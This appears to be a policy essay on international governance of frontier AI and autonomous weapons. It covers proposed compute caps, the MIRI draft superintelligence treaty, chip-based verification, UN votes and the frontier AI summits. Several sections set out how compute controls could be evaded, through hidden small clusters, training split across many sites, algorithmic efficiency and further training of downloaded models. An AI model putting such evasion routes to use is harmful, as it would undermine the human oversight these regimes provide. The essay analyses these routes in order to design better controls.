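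That reply works for training, but less well for copies of a finished model, which run on far fewer chips. The threshold would also become less useful over time. OpenAI's founders wrote in the same post that the cost of building superintelligence "decreases each year" and that the number of developers was rising quickly. If a dangerous model becomes cheap enough to train in an ordinary data centre, inspectors who check only the largest ones will miss it.

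Afina and Lewis also objected in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI, whereas governments had created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do. They feared that speculation about extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. Governments in Geneva had also disagreed about whether to act before the harm was obvious. Supporters of an agency reply that building an inspectorate takes years, so governments that wait for proof may not have one when they need it. This is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show what powers the agency should have.

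Afina and Lewis still supported an international agency that would gather evidence, as the UN's climate panel does, and suggested that an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union could take on the work. For approving products, they preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons in five arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls. They concluded that verification is essential. Their clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, and other countries learned its scale only from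 defectors.

Inspectors don't catch everything. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA investigated Iran's secret nuclear programme after an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. An AI agency might likewise depend on whistleblowers and foreign intelligence to know where to look.

The study also supports some of the complaints about Geneva. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide everything by consensus, and Russia has used this to hold up changes to the control lists. Other governments responded with export controls outside the arrangement. But majority voting did not solve the problem of enforcement at the OPCW. It suspended Syria's rights in 2021 over the country's use of chemical weapons, and Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

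Wasil and colleagues also considered a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, modeled on START. Such an agreement can avoid the gridlock of a large consensus body, but it depends heavily on the relationship between the two countries. Russia stopped allowing START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The five cases suggest that an agency needs a right of inspection and some means of acting on what it finds, neither of which a good voting rule provides. They don't show which design would work best for AI, since the technologies and the politics differ so much.

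### The Advisory Body's decision

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI was the first official group mandated to consider these proposals in detail. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. Gill was a member, and his office housed the secretariat. Its terms of reference allowed the body to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency.

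In its final report, published in September 2024, the body declined to recommend an international AI agency. It wrote that its consultations had made clear that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". Member states had also shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The report concentrated on what governments could achieve within a year, and recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue, among other measures. A footnote lists the eleven principles from the autonomous weapons talks, agreed in 2019, among the norms on which AI governance could build.

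The body also doubted the nuclear comparison. It pointed out that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, much of which governments control, while AI's most powerful capabilities "span industry and States". It added that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and expected weaponised AI to be neither. This last point is more convincing for small armed drones than for frontier AI.

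Ian Bremmer, one of the body's two rapporteurs, had already argued against copying older institutions. In *The AI power paradox*, he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, complained that people were "shoehorning AI into existing or historical governance frameworks". The body took a slightly milder position. It studied aviation, finance and climate institutions as well as the IAEA, and advised governments to decide which functions they needed before choosing a model.

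It also did not rule out an agency permanently. It listed possible functions, including setting safety standards, investigating incidents, monitoring systems that might threaten international peace, and verifying that countries met their obligations. Governments might reconsider if developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable AI, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. Until then, experts would monitor developments and the scientific panel could commission research on the question.

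These conditions are hard to use as triggers. The report does not define them precisely or appoint anyone to declare them met, and member states would decide whether to begin a formal process. The body itself warned that AI is so fast and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. An agency would need a founding agreement, staff and inspection methods before it could act, so a government that took this warning seriously would have to start negotiating before the conditions were met.

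## Proposals to limit computing power, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's founders had not specified the threshold above which their proposed agency would oversee AI projects. In November 2023, Anthony Aguirre of FLI suggested one that inspectors could measure. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), he argued that governments should cap both the compute used to train any one neural network (the type of program behind today's leading models) and the speed at which anyone may run it. He added that the essay gave his own opinions, not FLI's official position.

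Compute attracted him partly because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do, since developers who used more of it had reliably produced more capable models. Officials can also count and audit it, and large amounts of it are scarce, like enriched uranium. Anyone can easily copy software across a border, but the chips used to train a leading model are expensive and very hard to make. Only ASML builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them.

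In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, estimated that about three factories worldwide make all the main processors for AI chips. If he is right, inspectors could track nearly all new chips by recording what leaves those factories, although China has its own emerging supply chain.

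### A number instead of a definition

In Geneva, governments argued for years over how to define an autonomous weapon. A compute cap avoids that kind of dispute because an inspector only has to decide whether a model's developer used more than the permitted number of operations, not whether the model is intelligent or dangerous.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about treaties in general, observing that numerical limits are common because they prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". It cites the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The paper does not mention the talks on autonomous weapons, and Aguirre's case for compute caps does not rely on them either, so these advocates did not draw the contrast with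 Geneva themselves.

The contrast is also imperfect, because governments could have put a number in a weapons treaty too. Campaigners rejected the 2019 idea of a ban based on weight and explosive charge because it would spare the larger weapons, not because it would be hard to measure. A numerical limit can make it clear whether a rule covers a particular system, but governments still have to agree on which systems the rule should cover. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

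Counting operations also requires rules. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, his longer 2025 version of the essay, Aguirre proposed counting every computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation and any later training. If a developer used a large model to generate training data for a small one, the large model's training would count toward the small model's total. The count would stop wherever a person had made a "significant change" to the material, and it would exclude trial models that a person had rejected. Companies could dispute which changes are significant, but engineers can probably settle such questions more easily than diplomats can agree on a definition of autonomy.

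Because their draft bans superintelligence, Scher and colleagues still had to define it. They define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A government therefore could not escape the compute limits by defining superintelligence narrowly, as Britain had done with autonomous weapons.

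### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre left the exact limits open in 2023, but his examples used about 10²⁵ FLOP for training, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running a model. In 2025 he proposed 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model, increases of a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold in under two years. He noted that 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any developer had yet used for a model. The cap would limit developers only if governments eventually stopped raising it above the largest existing model.

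The caps proposed in 2025 would apply to companies that create or host models, not to their users. The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover all the compute behind any output of a model, including the compute used to run it. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first with quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof.

Aguirre's caps would apply to every industry and purpose, but he proposes exemptions from strict liability. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system lacked one of those three properties, used no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow, or was safe and controllable. The most powerful systems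 below the caps would also need government approval before training.

He expected enforcement to begin in the United States, without waiting for a treaty:

1. The US government asks companies that operate in the country, or that use chips made there, to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. It can withdraw the request if other countries refuse to do the same.
2. Within about a year, companies register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in large clusters work only with regular permission from a remote "governor", which by default would be the chips' manufacturer.
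3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency similar to the IAEA. Members restrict exports of the best chips to countries that stay out.
4. The agency receives usage data directly from the chips. Member states agree on limits with it and make them law, and it can lower or raise them later.

In 2023 Aguirre called for "a new UN agency", but the 2025 version of the proposal refers only to an international one. Neither version includes a voting rule. The agency would settle the limits "via discussion with the signatories", so one government might still be able to delay the others.

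### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

Scher and colleagues, who come from AI safety research rather than diplomacy or disarmament, wrote a full agreement in fifteen articles. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of their text, states that its authors are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

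Their limits are much lower than Aguirre's. Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A developer who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

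The draft also covers chips, measuring computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that developers commonly use for AI. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

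A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the agreement's executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues wanted few decision-makers so that the agreement could adapt quickly, and they thought the agreement would fail without both countries.

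This veto works like the CCW's consensus rule, but with two potential objectors instead of 128, and those two are the countries whose objections would matter most. China and the United States could apparently each block an inspection of a suspected site on their own territory. The two governments would also monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence, and inspectors would already be present at declared facilities. A veto would do the most damage at hidden sites, where there would be no inspectors.

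The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version has a different council, with fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority can approve an inspection. Members try for 24 hours to reach consensus on changes to the technical limits, then vote. The United States or China could therefore be outvoted, which would make the agreement harder to obstruct but also harder for either to accept. Any single state could still block an amendment to the main articles. The text provides for a review conference every three years, the first in Geneva.

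Both versions make the agreement hard to leave. A government must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. Afterwards, other countries could take "protective actions" if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. These begin with sanctions but can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. They could also target states that never joined. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a government prepared to break the agreement would have little reason to give up its chips first, so the terms depend on other countries' willingness to use force.

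In their annotations, Scher and colleagues cite the CCW as a precedent for banning a technology early. They quote its protocol on blinding lasers beside their own first article, then point out that the protocol does not prevent anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They wanted a stronger commitment, covering any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a measure, not that it will work. They do not discuss how states agreed on the laser protocol, or why the same convention had failed to produce one on autonomous weapons.

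Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to adopt the draft soon. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They also accepted that a halt would mean losing useful technology and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry.

### What each cap would catch

Dividing a cap on total operations by the number of chips, and then by the speed of each chip, gives the number of seconds the chips need to reach the cap. An H100 is rated at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic.

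Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unregistered under the draft agreement, would together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days.

| Training compute | Rule at this level | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
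| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues require approval | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues ban new models | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Aguirre requires a report | 50 years | 290 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre bans the model | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

These times depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assumed that a developer would use less precise numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, and would run the chips at half their maximum speed. On that basis, sixteen chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five. They still thought this was slow enough to make cheating impractical.

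The two proposals would have treated existing models very differently. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under Aguirre's 2025 rules, OpenAI could have trained it after reporting the run, but the run used about twenty times the draft agreement's limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below Aguirre's reporting threshold but used about three times the draft's limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would let people keep using these, partly because anyone could already download many of them.

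Neither cap would affect most specialised scientific models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to Aguirre. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so its developers would not have needed permission under either plan.

Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at their rated speed, all working on the output of one system. He counts only the computations that can affect a given output, so copies of a model that answer different users would seem to count separately, while copies that pass work to one another would count together.

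### Verification through chips

Inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Aguirre wanted to use features built into the chips to help with this. Most modern phones have a protected component that lets the owner disable a stolen handset remotely, and AI chips could use similar features. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working after a set number of operations until the governor renewed its licence.

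A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering a coded signal from a station. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches the station within a millisecond of the signal being sent, the chip must be within 150 kilometres.

Aguirre thought existing chips already had the features for a first version of this system. Scher and colleagues were less confident, because a government that wanted to cheat could tamper with the chips in its possession. They cited an estimate that chips secure enough for this purpose were two to five years away. Until then, they proposed using inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and requiring owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor.

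One proposed method relies on the fact that chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running it for separate users exchange little. Inspectors could therefore fit slow cables between groups of chips, which would still let the chips run models but make a large training run very inefficient. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work that an operator had declared and check that they got the same result.

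The largest sites would be hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a cluster of 100,000 needs as much as a city, and power lines that can carry it. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They were unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expected those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Small clusters matter more under a low cap than under a high one. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the draft agreement's training limit in a month but would need 79 years to exceed Aguirre's. The draft gives more protection if governments obey it, but requires them to find far smaller sites. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so people had a reason to hide some of the chips that Scher's group wanted to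 register.

### More efficient algorithms

A compute cap becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over six years, a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model trained at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A single advance can also reduce the requirement suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

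DeepSeek-V3 suggests that developers were still finding ways to train capable models with less compute. It used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, yet in August 2025 Scher and colleagues described it as near the state of the art. The reporting rule Aguirre published that year would not have covered it.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates that better software could make compute about a trillion times more effective. It also estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the limit in the draft agreement. A program that learned as efficiently as a human brain could therefore reach adult ability without exceeding that limit. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but the comparison shows that 10²⁴ FLOP is safe only with the methods available in 2025.

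Aguirre accepted most of this. He wrote that governments might have to lower the cap over time, and that compute might eventually become "largely irrelevant" as a measure. As hardware got cheaper, the rules would also begin to cover ordinary computers. He defended the cap as a way to gain time. His liability and licensing rules would still apply to a dangerous system that used little compute.

Scher and colleagues went further and proposed banning the research itself. Their agreement would prohibit or control work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues counted about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, few enough to make this conceivable. But in his talk Scher called verifying a research ban one of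 the plan's weak points, and a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

The research ban also brings back the problem of definition that the compute cap was meant to avoid. It covers work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, but not work on particular applications such as drug discovery. A new training method might contribute to both. The technical body would decide whether the ban applied, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. The two governments could disagree about the word "materially" as easily as governments in Geneva disagreed about "autonomy".

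### Training across many sites

Developers might also avoid detection by dividing a training run among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in eighteen days. In practice they would be much slower, because ordinary internet connections cannot carry the data that the chips need to exchange.

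The draft agreement has two rules against hiding a cluster by spreading its chips across several sites. Chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster wherever they are, so the owner would have to register them. The agreement also restricts research into training across scattered sites, which might otherwise overcome the slow connections between them. Scher acknowledged that limits on the connections between chips might stop working if such training methods improved. A research ban cannot remove a method that is already public, and inspectors would then have to look for clusters of a size that the drafters already considered difficult to find.

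Aguirre's higher cap is much harder to evade this way. The same hundred clusters would need about fifty years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, even with perfect connections between them. To break the cap within a few years, a developer would have to hide tens of thousands of chips, which would probably be harder than dividing up the work.

### Compute spent after the initial training

Developers can improve a model after its initial training by training it further, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, or by letting it work longer on each question. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of a shift toward these methods in OpenAI's "o-series" of reasoning models, which began in 2024. If much of a model's ability comes from these later stages, a cap that covers only the initial training would not limit that ability.

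The draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training is meant to deal with part of this, but it is the easiest of the draft's prohibitions to evade. Someone could download a powerful model and train it further on sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register. The chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or ten weeks on the paper's own assumptions. They would need about five years to reach the limit on new models.

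Aguirre counts the compute used to train a model further and to run it, as well as the compute used in its initial training. Under his rules, a team of AI agents working together on 100,000 H100s for 290 days would use up the entire allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP, even without counting the models' training. But this is very generous for systems that might be doing AI research. An auditor would also have to trace which computations had contributed to which output, which is harder than adding up the compute in one training run.

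The draft by Scher and colleagues did not cap the compute used to run models. They thought that monitoring what models do would be far more invasive than checking whether someone is training a new one, and might become impossible as models improved. They proposed stopping training early, while governments could still safely leave existing models in use. In August 2025 they judged that those models did not seem capable enough to advance the development of superintelligence just by running. That might no longer have held by November 2026, when FLI condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself, and a government that adopted the draft then would have had to ask whether the models already in use could do the research it wanted to ban.

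## The turn to the General Assembly and to summits, 2023 to August 2026

In November 2023, the month Anthony Aguirre published his proposal for compute caps, governments took autonomous weapons and frontier AI to new venues. On 1 November, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The same day, officials, researchers and company representatives met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on frontier AI safety. Neither meeting could produce binding rules, but no single government could stop either.

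### Three resolutions on autonomous weapons

Austria had been preparing the move to New York for a year. In October 2022 it delivered a joint statement there for 70 states, asking governments to intensify their work on autonomous weapons. The next round in Geneva gave those states another reason to look elsewhere. In May 2023 Flávio Damico, who chaired the expert group, proposed a detailed set of conclusions. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* reports that delegates kept the word "control" only by deleting "human" before it. India had opposed a passage on investigating incidents, and delegates dropped it. They did agree that states must not use an autonomous weapon that is incapable of complying with humanitarian law, a formula Boulanin calls "rather tautological".

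That autumn Austria and a group of countries from several regions, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed a resolution in the General Assembly. They proposed new ones in 2024 and 2025. Each resolution went through two votes, one in the First Committee and one in the full Assembly, and every UN member could vote in both.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Against in the full Assembly | What the Assembly decided |
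|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | The Secretary-General should collect views and report |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Two days of informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | CCW parties should work to complete the elements of an instrument |

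The totals varied partly because attendance did. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 26 members as not voting, which accounts for most of the drop from 164 to 152.

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2025. India voted against the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed the text nor abstained in 2025. China abstained all three times. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, although all six had voted yes the year before. These countries are near Russia and may have become warier of limits on weapons they might need, but that is only a guess. In 2025 only Poland among the six abstained, according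 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

None of the three resolutions opened negotiations, and over three years the Assembly's texts moved closer to the CCW. In 2023 the UN General Assembly called for action "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) went slightly further and asked the group to finish its work early, preferably by the end of 2025. It also reaffirmed the Assembly's own role in international peace and security. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) left out that reaffirmation and stressed the need to deal with the weapons within the CCW, "with a view to future negotiations".

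### Vienna and the New York consultations

Between the first two resolutions, Austria held the largest conference on the subject so far. More than 1,000 people from 144 countries and from international organisations, industry, universities and campaign groups came to Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister, called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". His closing summary supported the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. By early 2025, 40 states had endorsed it, fewer than a third of the countries represented.

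Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, was also there. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, quotes him calling the CCW "a dead end" because of its consensus rule and saying that states should negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly. Five months earlier, he had called for a new UN agency to limit compute. This is one of the clearest documented links between the two subjects, since he was campaigning on both at once and had explicitly drawn a lesson about forums from the weapons talks. He did not mention that lesson in his essay on compute.

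Klare reports that most states at the conference, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, also wanted to negotiate a treaty. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, Britain and the United States still thought the CCW was the most appropriate forum.

In July 2024 António Guterres published the report the Assembly had requested. His office had received 58 submissions on behalf of more than 73 countries, and another 33 from campaigners, scientists and others. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that the submissions largely repeated positions governments had taken in Geneva, but that the report also covered countries outside the CCW and questions of ethics, human rights and security. Guterres urged states to adopt a binding treaty by the end of 2026. He wanted it to prohibit, among other things, autonomous weapons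 that target people, a ban the Geneva talks had not agreed on.

The New York consultations began on 12 May 2025 with sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics. The Assembly had let civil society participate fully, whereas Russia had tried to remove campaigners from the expert group's meeting in 2022. Ninety-six states attended the consultations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The CCW has more parties than that, and it is unclear how many of the 96 had never taken part in Geneva.

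Two days was also very little time. The expert group has ten days a year and had not finished its work in eight years. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led the work on the resolutions, told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that he regretted the length of the consultations and the lack of a clearer focus on new rules. The 2025 resolution encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but did not provide for a second round of consultations.

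### Why the Assembly did not open a rival negotiation

There may well have been enough votes to open negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, published in August 2026, counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a binding instrument. A two-thirds majority would be 129 if all 193 members voted, and fewer if some abstained. Only six states had opposed the 2025 resolution, though that resolution did not open negotiations.

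Kmentt had been one of the architects of the initiative that led to the nuclear weapons ban, which the General Assembly launched by majority vote without the nuclear-armed states. He moved more slowly on autonomous weapons because, he explained in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kmentt, 2025), there was "not yet a sufficient partnership" for taking the talks elsewhere. Some Western states shared his frustration but feared a treaty that left out the major powers and restricted only their own armies.

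Those states had bargaining power because Austria wanted their votes. Boulanin reports that the United States, Britain and France supported the 2023 resolution on condition that it name the expert group as the main forum. Diplomats whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed described a deliberate strategy of keeping such states' support while broadening the discussion in New York. In 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a few highly militarised states demanded changes that made the text much narrower. A majority in the Assembly can outvote such states, but members that want them in a future treaty still negotiate with them.

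In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the expert group until 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's new chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, collected the emerging points of agreement in a "rolling text", which he revised after each round. Many states argued that the group should at least complete this mandate before anyone started a competing process. The argument became more persuasive as the draft improved. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, and by August 2026 more than 70 had said so.

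Kmentt thought the Western states' caution was shortsighted. The first tier of the proposed treaty would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, so a government that refuses to accept it until Russia does is keeping open an option it considers illegal, and accepting that its adversaries may keep it too. This argument is good for the first tier but less convincing for the second, which might limit the area, duration or targets of otherwise lawful attacks, because an army could put itself at a disadvantage by accepting limits that its enemy rejects.

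The strategy had mixed results. Britain and France neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained, but the United States voted against it, even though the text had moved closer to the American position on the forum. Around the same time, the United States called the expert group "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons.

Russia never accepted that the resolutions were modest. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegation accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the expert group with a parallel track in New York. It argued that the group already included the states developing the technology and was open to countries outside the CCW. The group is open to those countries, but the right to attend is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to send specialists to Geneva. Kmentt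 notes that many countries of the global South are absent from the group.

### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea tried another approach with the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which covered all military uses of AI, from logistics to target selection. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023. Boulanin, who attended, counted 2,500 participants, compared with about 200 at a typical meeting of the expert group. He also counted 80 governments, though others say there were 60. The call to action was endorsed by 57 governments.

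A summit does not need every government's agreement, but the drafting was no more open as a result. Boulanin heard complaints that a small group of mainly Western states had written the call to action and circulated it too late for others to study. The organisers then listed countries as endorsers unless they opted out. India, Brazil and South Africa declined to endorse it. Campaigners objected that arms companies were displaying their products at the event and that the text avoided the subject of autonomous weapons. Several observers thought the call to action added nothing to the eleven principles states had adopted by consensus in Geneva in 2019.

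The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a twenty-point "Blueprint for Action", which 63 countries endorsed. China, India and Israel took part but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries represented endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. By then American policy had changed. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites a 2025 national security strategy that promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and compares calls for international safeguards in that climate to "screaming into the void".

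Voluntary texts can also be weakened, as happened with the political declaration that the United States had presented in The Hague. The original version referred to AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Some governments were reluctant to endorse this because they thought it implied that nuclear weapons were legitimate, so the United States removed the passage. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the revised declaration. No one had a veto, but a sponsor who wants many signatures has the same reason as a chair in Geneva to delete passages that deter governments from signing.

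In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the UN General Assembly, where only Russia and North Korea opposed their resolution. The United States supported it but voted against its successor in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and arranged further discussions in Geneva. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The 2025 resolution created no such regime and only invited governments to exchange views.

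On the same day, the Assembly also voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. It was more specific than the others and demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France and Britain joined Russia and the United States in voting against it. The other resolutions may therefore have won large majorities partly because they required little of the states with the weapons.

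### The frontier AI summits

The British government limited the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to civilian uses of frontier AI. Boulanin writes that observers saw this as an effort to avoid competing with existing talks, including the weapons talks in the CCW.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could pose serious risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and that governments should address them together. They did not set limits on any system, and Britain had not planned the summit as a discussion of regulation. The summit's practical result was a plan for companies to test advanced models before and after release while governments built up their own capacity to test them.

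The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had four main results, which Palayer and Bruun list:

- Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity, but China did not.
- Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to a network of government safety institutes that November.
- Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to manage the risks of their most advanced models and report on their progress.
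- A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented an interim report on what researchers knew about those risks.

The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit have no counterpart in the talks on autonomous weapons. A treaty binds governments, which must then regulate the companies on their territory, whereas the summit dealt directly with the firms that build the leading models. But the promises were voluntary and each company decided how to carry them out, so an inspector from the kind of agency that OpenAI's founders had proposed could not have enforced them.

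In February 2025 the summit series moved to Paris, where the French hosts gave more attention to investment, public-interest AI and jobs. About sixty countries signed the main statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Blanchard and Goussac note that discussions held as part of the summit also covered human control over AI-enabled weapons, and France published a separate declaration on this, which was also voluntary.

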